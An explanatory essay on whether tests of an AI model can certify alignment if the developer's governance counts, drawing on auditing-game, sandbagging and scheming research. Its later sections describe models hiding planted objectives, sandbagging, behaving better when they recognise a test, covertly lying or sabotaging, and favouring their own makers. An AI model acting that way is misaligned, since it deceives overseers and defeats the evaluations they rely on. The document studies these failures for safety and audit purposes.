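# Can tests of an AI model certify alignment if the developer's governance is part of alignment?

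## The question and its terms

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people intend. Researchers and companies usually assess alignment by giving a trained model tasks or examining its internal workings. If alignment also depends on how the model's developer runs itself, can tests of the model alone certify it?

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are programs that companies train on very large amounts of text. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best available. A frontier developer is a company that trains or substantially extends such a system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all qualify.

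### Two definitions of alignment

On the model-only definition, alignment is a property of the trained model, whoever maintains it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines alignment as "the propensity of an AI model or system" to use its capabilities as people intend, or in keeping with their values or norms. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a shorter definition that the researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2018, which calls an AI system "intent aligned" with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Under either definition, a company can be the party whose wishes the model should follow, but the company's own conduct is not part of alignment.

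The institution-inclusive definition also requires that the developer maintaining the model be soundly governed. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems and "the institutions that shape them" to be aligned, at the same time, with what people care about. Their institutions include markets and states as well as companies, so a definition that includes no institution beyond the developer requires less than they do. Their reason is that a system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals are bad for other people. For example, a recommendation engine tuned for engagement does what the platform wants, but its users can end up scrolling compulsively against their own deeper aims. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* argues that because corporations create and own AI systems, the systems will inherit corporate objectives.

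In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through economics. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who may want different things or know more than the principal. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and allows many principals, including users, the company and the people the system affects. Misalignment can then come from a badly specified objective, the principals' inability to see what the system is doing, or conflict among the principals, and fixing one of these need not fix the others. For example, a system with an accurate objective and transparent workings can still serve its owner at everyone else's expense. LaCroix concludes that technical design cannot "solve" alignment and that institutions have to keep managing it.

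Researchers dispute which kind of definition to use. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that "aligned" describes a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what the target is and what is supposed to match it. They find that researchers disagree about both. For some, the thing that should match the target is a model's behaviour on particular tasks. For others it is deployed systems in their social setting, or the goal that a future, far more capable system would optimise for. None of these is quite the developer as an organisation, though the social reading comes close because it does not assume that the thing being aligned is a technical artefact.

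One argument for the narrow definition is that it keeps the claim testable. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if people treat harmful outcomes as proof of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure and nobody can test for it independently. A definition that covered everything a company might do badly could have much the same problem. Großmann does not support the narrow definition either, and denies that anyone can verify alignment as a general property of a model. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, split the problem in two. Their direct alignment problem is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals. Their social alignment problem concerns the system's effects on everyone else, and solving it depends partly on enforcing norms on developers and operators. A person can accept this distinction and still use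 "alignment" on its own to refer only to the model.

One argument for counting governance as part of alignment is that users only encounter a model through an organisation that runs it and can change it, so a claim about the model alone may be out of date a month later. Two people could agree on every fact about a developer and its model and still disagree about whether the model is aligned, so the dispute is partly about what the word means. The definition still matters in practice because it determines what a company may claim once its model has passed its tests. Experiments cannot settle which definition to use, so any evidence needs to be interpreted under each one.

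### What changes after release

Even the model-only definition gets more complicated when a model changes over time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests that claims about alignment surviving gains in capability should refer to the behaviour that results from "a particular process for improving that system's capabilities", such as one type of retraining. For a frontier model, the developer usually chooses and runs that process.

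After a model goes on sale, its developer can still change what users get in several ways. It can change the weights by training the model on additional data, which engineers call fine-tuning. It can rewrite the system instructions, the standing text that the model receives before each user's messages. It can tighten or loosen the safeguards around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests before the model processes them. It can also withdraw the model, perhaps moving its users to a successor that behaves differently.

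Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this as a formula, B = f(M, S, C). B is the behaviour of the system in use, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (the prompt, memory, document retrieval, user interface and tools), and C is the context, including the users, the kind of task and the oversight structure. Further training changes M, while new system instructions change S but not M, so the same weights can behave quite differently in two deployments. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

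Control over alignment is also sometimes split between organisations. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) lists the materials that organisations use in alignment: datasets of people's preferences between answers, guidelines for the workers who label them, written principles, benchmark criteria and guardrails. A company selling a consumer device with a language model inside may control the user interactions used for fine-tuning, while the company that built the model controls the training method. Asking whether "the developer" is well governed can therefore mean asking about both companies.

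### Tests of the model and governance of the developer

Model-level evaluation is any test of the model itself, whether behavioural or interpretability-based. A behavioural test scores what a model outputs or does in set situations. The benchmark TruthfulQA, for example, scores whether a model's answers to a fixed set of questions are truthful. An interpretability test examines the model's internal computations. One approach that Großmann mentions looks for misbehaviour in attention maps, which record how much weight the model gives to each part of its input. Interpretability tests are attractive because a model might give unobjectionable answers while having a hidden objective, a goal that it pursues without disclosing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues use "model-level" more narrowly, for properties that training puts into the weights, and call tests of outputs "response-level". Tests of either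 kind are model-level in the broad sense, because they don't examine the people running the model.

Developer governance covers three things about those people: their update process, their incentives and the oversight they work under.

The update process is how a developer changes a model, its instructions or its safeguards. Suppose that a product team rewrites the system instructions to make a model friendlier. The developer may require the new instructions to go through the safety tests that the model passed at launch, or may release them straight to users. The launch results don't show which. Older branches of safety engineering offer only partial guidance, because practitioners have historically treated the decision to deploy as the critical point and paid less attention to later updates, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Frontier AI developers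 work on a much faster cycle than those older fields, and users can adapt the models too.

Incentives are the rewards and pressures on the people making those decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product launches on time. Some companies have tried to soften the profit motive through their legal structure. Weiss (2026, *Arizona State Law Journal*) finds that caps on profit are often ineffective or easy to get around, especially when investors have strategic aims or can benefit indirectly.

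Oversight is the power of someone outside the product team to see what is happening and stop it. For example, a board may be able to block a release or dismiss the chief executive. Weiss warns policymakers against reading too much into such formal arrangements and advises them to look, case by case, at how power is actually distributed within the company. The three parts also overlap. A safety lead may have the authority to hold back an update, which is a matter of oversight, but decline to use it because a rival is about to launch.

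### What "certify" demands

To certify a model is to state, on evidence an outsider can check, that a defined claim about it holds under stated conditions for a stated time. "This model is aligned" is not certifiable because it specifies no standard, conditions or period. A hypothetical certifiable claim is that version 3 of a model, with specified instructions and filters, refuses at least 999 in 1,000 requests for help with chemical weapons from a specified test set. The model could fail to meet that standard, and the certification would lapse when the developer changed the weights, the instructions or the filters.

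Safety engineers have long used documents of this kind, mainly the safety case, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The controls a system needs depend heavily on that environment. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail residents, while in a factory the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Some standards let engineers analyse a component apart from its eventual use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. An electric motor for a car might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and the engineer has to work through every arrangement. A general-purpose language model presents the same difficulty, with far more possible uses.

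Checking by outsiders is a separate requirement, because readers cannot tell whether a company has reported its own results accurately. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true, and they want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information to do it. They also want every finding to come with validity conditions, which are circumstances that must continue to hold for the finding to remain valid, and to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails.

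Certifying a claim takes much more than giving some evidence for it. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 50% chance of being aligned. In this invented example, an aligned model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one would pass 50% of the time. A pass should then raise the assessor's confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to about 66%. That is useful evidence, but no one would certify the model on that basis.

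### Two ways for tests to fall short

People who doubt that tests can certify alignment often conflate two objections. One is that the tests may fail to establish even the model's own alignment. The other is that flawless tests of the model would still not examine the developer's governance.

The complaint about the model has considerable support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the gap worse. If the misaligned model in the invented example could recognise the test and behave well during it, passing 95 times in 100, the same pass would raise the assessor's confidence only from 50% to 51%. Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that describe evaluation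 procedures, and the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Großmann takes this result to suggest that evaluation awareness can inflate measured safety.

Großmann also cites Agarwal's mathematical result that a finite set of observations cannot in general certify a non-trivial alignment property over an unbounded range of inputs. These are worst-case results, as Großmann grants, and a narrow property of a restricted system may be checkable. They count much more against the sweeping certificate than against the modest one about chemical weapons.

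Better tests would answer some of these complaints, but not the one about the institution, which would stand even if an assessor could read a model's goals directly from its weights. The weights contain no record of who can overrule the safety team or what the company plans to change next month. An assessor needs other evidence for that, such as governance records, interviews with staff, and training-run assessments, which examine how the developer trained the model and responded to warning signs. Brundage and colleagues say that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, so rigorous evaluations of models in isolation cannot settle every safety claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that existing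 methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It adds that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives and more accountability to use them.

How much it matters that the developer's governance has not been examined depends on how alignment is defined. If alignment includes sound governance, a company whose model has passed every test has still not shown that the model is aligned. If alignment is a property of the model alone, the claim can stand without any inspection of the company, but only for the version tested. Governance still affects the claim's validity, because the company decides how long that version stays in use.

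## Whether a test of a model can support a claim about its developer

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that testing a model's weights does not settle how a product built on those weights will behave. This claim is narrower than any claim about developers but leads towards one. In their formula, B = f(M, S, C), behaviour (B) depends on the weights (M), the scaffolding (S) and the context (C). Someone who has tested only M cannot work out B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference, and Vishwarupe and colleagues think that neither is usually true of a product in use. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that two different situations would produce the same data, so no one can tell from the data which is real.

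Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two medical advice systems that run on the same model. System A returns the model's first answer. System B makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, System A answers immediately, while System B points out what patient information is missing and gives no recommendation until the user supplies it. A test of the weights gives the same result for both systems because they share the same weights. Vishwarupe and colleagues also audit published benchmarks and try several scaffolds on real models, but their argument does not depend on those results.

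### Identical weights, different developers

The example does not address the developer, since both medical systems could belong to the same company. The following extension to developers is not in Vishwarupe and colleagues' paper.

Suppose two developers hold identical weights and, for now, use the same system instructions and filters and sell to similar customers. The careful developer reruns its safety tests before every change, and its safety lead can stop a release. The careless developer ships changes untested, and its safety lead answers to the head of sales. Companies that download the same openly published weights start in roughly this position, although they become developers in the full sense only if they train the model further.

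Every behavioural test gives the same result for both developers' models, apart from the randomness in how models pick words, and so does every interpretability test, because the internal computations are the same. Any procedure that uses only those results must therefore reach the same verdict on both. If the weights are misaligned, both models fail on either definition, so the same verdict can be correct for both. If the weights are good, both models are aligned on the model-only definition, and the tests could in principle lead to that verdict. But on the institution-inclusive definition only the careful developer's model is aligned, so a single verdict has to be wrong about one of them.

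The difference between the two developers shows up later. Today's behaviour depends on today's M, S and C, while next month's will also depend on any changes the developer makes to M and S. Testing the whole deployed system today would not distinguish the two developers, because their scaffolding and customers also match. Vishwarupe and colleagues include "oversight structure" in C, and an assessor could stretch that to cover the company's internal controls. But the assessor would have to inspect the company to find out what those controls are, and that is not a test of the product.

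Safety engineers have reached much the same conclusion from practice. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. One of their complaints was that the argument relied on tests of the product alone, which aviation, car-making, nuclear power and medical devices never treat as enough. They list four ways in which such an argument can fail:

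- The developer may update the model without controlling the changes, so that results for one version don't carry over to the next.
- The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have tampered with it.
- Commercial pressure may override safety judgements if nobody has the authority to veto a release.
- The people producing the evidence may lack the competence, or the freedom to report mistakes, that good evidence requires.

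All four failures could happen at the careless developer and not at the careful one. Barrett and colleagues support the list with evidence from older industries and from accidents such as the faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which affected 8.5 million Windows systems. They did not measure how often AI developers fail in these ways.

### What a pass is worth

Identical weights are an extreme case. In practice, developers' models differ, and well-run companies may be more likely to produce models that pass. A pass could then be some evidence of good governance, though not proof. The probabilities below are all invented, to illustrate how strong that evidence could be.

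On the institution-inclusive definition, a claim of alignment is true only if both the model and its developer are sound. The claim therefore cannot be more likely than the less likely of these two conditions. If an assessor is 95% confident that the model is sound and 60% confident that the developer is, the claim is between 55% and 60% likely, or 57% if the two conditions are independent. Even if perfect tests raised confidence in the model to 100%, the claim would still be only 60% likely.

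The assessor's confidence that the developer is soundly governed can rise above 60% only if the test results are also evidence about the developer. Suppose models from soundly governed developers pass a test 95% of the time, and models from unsoundly governed developers pass 80% of the time. The gap is small because a pass is commercially valuable, and a badly run company with good engineers can usually get one. Out of 100 developers, 60 are sound and 57 of those pass, while 40 are unsound and 32 of those pass. Of the 89 that pass, 57 are sound, or about 64%, so a pass raises the assessor's confidence by about four points.

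A failure would be more informative. Only 3 sound developers fail, compared with 8 unsound ones, so confidence that the developer is sound would fall from 60% to about 27%. The table shows how both results change with the pass rate among unsound developers, with the other figures unchanged.

| Pass rate among unsound developers | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
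| 95% (no difference from sound developers) | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 50% | 74% | 13% |
| 20% | 88% | 9% |

The top row matches the identical-weights example, in which tests reveal nothing about the developer. The test in the bottom row would measure governance fairly well, if anyone could build it.

Running more tests on the same model raises confidence less than independent tests would. The same engineers trained the model, and a company that prepares well for one safety test will probably prepare well for the next. Passing fifteen independent tests like the one in the 80% row would raise confidence from 60% to about 95%. But if every model that passes the first test also passes the rest, passing the other fourteen does not raise confidence any further.

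There are good reasons to treat such figures cautiously. Barrett and colleagues weighed DeepMind's evidence in the same way, by asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They did not publish point estimates because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The 80% figure here is a guess. To replace it with a measurement, someone would have to grade developers' governance without looking at their models' test results.

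### Is the argument true by definition?

A sceptic could say that the argument is trivial. If alignment includes governance, tests that leave out governance can't establish alignment, just as a test drive can't show that a car's owner will have it serviced.

The sceptic is right that anyone who includes governance in the definition of alignment and then concludes that no test of a model can prove alignment has mostly restated the definition. But the size of the gap in the table is an empirical question. Badly governed developers might produce noticeably worse models, in which case tests of models would be a good guide to governance.

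The identical-weights example doesn't depend on the institution-inclusive definition. Someone who holds the model-only definition could easily claim that a product will keep refusing requests for help with chemical weapons for the next twelve months. That claim doesn't mention any institution, but it is still more likely to be true of the careful developer's product. The sceptic can avoid this without inconsistency by limiting the claim to the version tested, but the certificate then expires at the next update.

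Whether governance belongs in the definition therefore depends partly on whether it changes what models do. LaCroix thinks it does, because a system's behaviour depends on who chose its objective, who can inspect the model and who has the authority to contest its deployment. This causal claim could be false of a particular company. Suppose a board has the power to veto releases, but the company would ship the same models without a board. Adding the board to the definition of alignment would then change how people talk about that company's models without improving any prediction about them.

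### A model as evidence about its maker

A better objection is that a model may show traces of how its developer works, because the developer made it. Developers choose alignment materials, such as preference data. According to *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, these materials together determine which values a model reproduces. If governance shapes those choices, tests could detect its effects on the model.

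There is some evidence for such traces. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models are more favourable about the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss them, using 25 prompt templates. They registered their analysis plan in advance and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own company's controversies than about other companies', and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the rest, xAI's models scored 0.15. Users would not notice this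 difference in ordinary conversations, and finding it took a statistical test across many answers.

Tests of models can reveal a bias that favors their developers' interests, but it is much less clear what that bias implies about governance. Finke and Casper leave three explanations open: developers built in the bias deliberately, developers caused it by accident, or it emerged as a form of misalignment. A deliberate bias would point to bad incentives, while an accidental one would suggest that the company's checks before release were not thorough enough, which is a fault in the update process. The models' answers could be the same in either case. The lack of a detectable bias at three companies also does not show that those companies are well run.

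Studies of political and moral values have mixed results. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated, in a fresh conversation, how favourable its own description was. Chinese models prompted in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders relatively favourably, while American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians relatively favourably. The researchers conclude that a model's ideological stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview.

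*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about moral values and compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. All twenty models answered more like the Americans. A model's country of origin had no detectable effect on this tilt on one questionnaire, and on the other its effect was about a tenth the size of the tilt. China's government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values, so here a formal rule on developers had little visible effect on the models' answers.

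Both studies could be right, because they covered different topics. Opinions of Hong Kong politicians are more sensitive for a Chinese company than opinions about divorce. I would have guessed that a developer's influence on its model is easiest to find on topics where the developer has a stake. The results on corporate controversies fit that guess, but three studies are not much evidence.

None of these studies measured an update process or a board's power to stop a release, so the pass rates in the table remain unknown. The objection does show that tests of models can provide evidence about developers, particularly when a model does badly. But a test could support a certificate only if badly governed developers' models usually failed it, even after the developers knew about it. Any developer can train its models to give balanced answers about itself without changing anything else about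 how it operates.

### A model that resists bad updates

Suppose instead that bad updates could not change a model's behaviour. The model might ignore system instructions that conflicted with its safety training, and further training might fail to shift it. The results of tests at release would then still hold a year later, and the careless developer could do less damage, so governance would matter less, at least for that model.

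Making a model resist updates reduces its correctability, which is people's ability to change it when they find something wrong. A model that resists every update also resists repairs. Ideally it would resist only bad updates, but it would often lack the information to identify them. For example, an instruction to discuss drug overdoses more freely might come from a poison-control service that needs it or from a product team that finds refusals annoying, and the wording could be the same. If the model instead accepts any update that the right people have authorised, someone has to decide who those people are and check what they authorise, which is again a question of governance. Even if a model is robust, its developer can remove the filters around it or replace it with a different model.

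An example with invented numbers can show when it is better to keep models correctable than to lock them. Suppose 10% of models that pass their tests have a serious flaw the tests missed. If nobody can change the models, 10% stay flawed. If developers can change them, suppose sound developers fix every flaw, while unsound developers fix none and also spoil one in ten of their good models. If 60% of developers are sound, about 7.6% of models end up flawed, so keeping them correctable is better. But if unsound developers spoil three good models in ten, about 14.8% end up flawed, and locking the models is better. The two options are equally good when unsound developers spoil about one good model in six. Whether to want a robust model therefore depends on how well governed developers are likely to be, even though robustness was supposed to make their governance matter less.

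*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) treats alignment as a governance challenge that people have to manage for as long as a system operates, and argues that the best they can achieve is a system that is "imperfect but correctable". It warns that the most dangerous drift begins when people believe they have achieved perfect alignment and stop watching. A very robust model with excellent test results would encourage that belief.

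### Certifying one part of the claim

Tests of the model might certify part of what the institution-inclusive definition requires, even if they can't certify all of it. Both definitions require the model itself to be aligned, and people often certify one necessary condition without certifying the rest. For example, a certificate for a lift's cable doesn't cover the motor, but passengers would still want the cable certified.

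This objection is correct, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept most of it. They say model-level tests remain useful for what they measure, can be repeated, and allow comparisons between companies. They complain that the field often puts comparability ahead of validity. They want researchers to state which deployed configurations their evidence supports, and a certificate with stated conditions already does that.

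A certificate for the model alone runs into the difficulty that McDermid and colleagues had with the electric motor, and the possibilities it would have to cover include anything the developer might later do to the model. The practical solution is to write the developer's obligations into the certificate as validity conditions, such as rerunning the tests before any change to the system instructions. Tests of the model cannot show whether the developer meets those conditions, so the certificate also needs some evidence about the company if it is to remain valid beyond the tested version.

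Buyers may also read "certified" as covering more than it does. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, holds that trust has to rest on real-world outcomes, which depend on organisational processes as well as on the model. A hospital that buys a model with a narrow certificate may not know that the certificate didn't cover the developer's update process. The certificate is still worth having, provided that it states this limit.

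### Whether safety is a property of models

In a related dispute about AI safety, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer safety questions by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can look just like an ordinary one, and the malicious part is the web page or file, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They make the same point about disinformation, since someone can use a model to summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

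Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful regardless of context and that models should refuse to produce it. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions and said that aligning models is not useless, so the two sides disagree mostly about how common the exceptions are.

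Both sides were writing about safety, and the argument applies only in part to alignment. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic count as AI safety, so the boundary between the two subjects is unclear. But the phishing example shows one way they differ. A model that writes a persuasive email for a criminal is doing what its user wants, so in Korinek and Balwit's terms it is directly aligned with that user and socially misaligned. The model is unsafe in the criminal's hands, but this does not show that alignment, on the model-only definition, lies outside the model.

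The argument also does not lead directly to the institution-inclusive definition. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which other companies usually run. If the missing context is a reason to count the developer's governance as part of alignment, it is also a reason to count the email provider's, and few people would accept that.

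Narayanan and Kapoor's points about incentives apply better to alignment. They suggest that the idea of safety as a model property persists because, if it were true, companies could decide confidently whether a model was safe to release, and liability would be easier to assign. They also argue that developers have little reason to look hard for misuse they cannot fix, since finding it would mean knowingly releasing a dangerous product. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead the search. A developer that suspected a deep flaw in its model's goals, and could not repair it before launch, would also have little reason to investigate.

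The missing-context problem is weaker for alignment. A model asked to write an email lacks facts about the recipient and the link, and examining its weights would not supply them. But a model carries a hidden objective from one setting to the next, so if it has one, the evidence is in its weights and behaviour. Researchers have planted such objectives in models to see whether tests can find them.

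## What behavioural and interpretability tests can detect

If alignment is defined as a property of the model alone, good enough tests of a model should find any misalignment it has. Researchers can measure how close current tests come to this by planting faults in a model, because they then know what the tests should find.

### Planted objectives

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, looks for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential one in 2025. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, and reward models have biases. Marks's team trained a model to exploit those biases and not to admit it. Four other teams then investigated the model, using techniques that included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training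 data. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Later papers give different explanations for the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the one team without the data failed. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite the game as support for interpretability, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without data. The successful teams had both the tools and the data, so the game doesn't show which explanation is right. If the data made the difference, the decisive evidence came from the developer's records, which an outside assessor can see only if the developer shares them.

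Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They started from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using one of two methods, one more effective than the other, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses at the end was right.

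Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a behavioural one in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The interpretability tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger training against confession. One interpretability tool, meant to make models more honest, cut success to 22.3% overall, partly because the models then confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Success on these averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

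The agent caused some of these failures. One model had been trained to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An interpretability tool found internal features for the format of programming tests, which was the right clue, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than misalignment that emerges more diffusely.

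Human auditors did badly at detecting sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team produced five models, of which two underperformed on certain tests and three were harmless but had odd, distracting habits. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models themselves, they classified two of the five correctly.

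Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove concealment. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including those in a practice game, and one team of auditors, so their results don't give a general detection rate.

### What a pass rate means

A test's sensitivity is the share of real faults it catches. Suppose a model passes 970 of 1,000 test scenarios, and the test never flags acceptable behaviour. The developer would report a 97% pass rate whatever the test's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 99%, the 30 flagged cases are nearly all the faults there are. If it is 60%, there are about 50 faults, and the model behaves acceptably in about 95% of scenarios.

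Sensitivity matters even more when the test is used to judge a whole model. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden objective. A test with 60% sensitivity detects 60 of them and passes the other 40 along with the 900 models without one, so about 4.3% of the models that pass have a hidden objective. At 99% sensitivity, the figure is about 0.1%. The table also includes a sensitivity of 22%, taken from the hardest group in AuditBench.

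| Sensitivity | Real misbehaviours behind 30 flagged cases | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass (10% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 50 | 4.3% |
| 22% | 136 | 8.0% |

These figures assume no false alarms, which is optimistic. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the agent was never wrong to suspect one. The auditors testing for sandbagging also faced harmless models, and in the first phase they flagged all of them. A test that flags every model has perfect sensitivity but can't help an assessor distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

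In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching can demonstrate misalignment but can "never provide robust evidence of alignment". This is reasonable as a claim about certification but goes too far as a claim about evidence in general, since passing a test that catches 60% of hidden objectives more than halves the chance that the model has one. However, nobody knows how often real safety tests catch faults that nobody planted.

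Barnett and Thiergart also show how much test results depend on the testers' skill. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of software vulnerability. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The benchmark tested capability, but a search for hidden objectives depends on the searchers' skill in much the same way.

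### Models that recognise a test

Sensitivity also falls if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research tests frontier models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (*A Science of Scheming*). In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of covert actions such as lying, sabotage and sandbagging. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against one type of covert behaviour, then measured many types using 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

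The training also made the models more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. When the researchers removed or inserted such remarks, the rate of covert actions changed, so some of the improvement may have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested.

The published numbers put a rough limit on how much of the improvement could have come from test awareness. If the percentages for covert action and for mentioning a test cover the same runs, and every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, its covert rate would have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%. That is still well below the 13.0% before training. On the same assumptions, o4-mini's rate would have been 5.8%, against 8.7% before training, so most of its improvement could have come from awareness.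 The limit doesn't account for runs in which a model might have recognised a test without mentioning it.

Models can learn to recognise tests without being trained to do so. During an experimental OpenAI capability training run with no safety training, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Apollo Research assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and found the highest rate it had observed. Apollo's verdicts are often comparative. In July 2026 it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models, which is useful to know but doesn't certify any of them as aligned.

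In the study with OpenAI, the researchers also planted a goal by training a version of o4-mini to covertly sabotage GPT-5. They then applied their training against covert actions, which mostly suppressed the sabotage, though a more determined search still found cases. They had not trained the model to resist correction, which would have made the problem harder.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this kind of uncertainty, which makes three assumptions:

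- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Models can respond to signs that distinguish tests from real use.
- Two possible models exist, one aligned and one not, that behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test of that kind can tell the two models apart. In every tested situation, both models give each possible reply with the same probability. Both are therefore equally likely to produce any given transcript, and no analysis of the transcripts can identify the model better than guessing.

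The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The second assumption explains how a misaligned model and an aligned twin that behavioural tests cannot distinguish from it could arise. The theorem does not establish how often training produces such a misaligned model, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result that does not make behavioural testing uninformative. Unlike in the case of two developers with identical weights, the two models here can have different weights, so a good enough interpretability test might distinguish them even though no behavioural test could.

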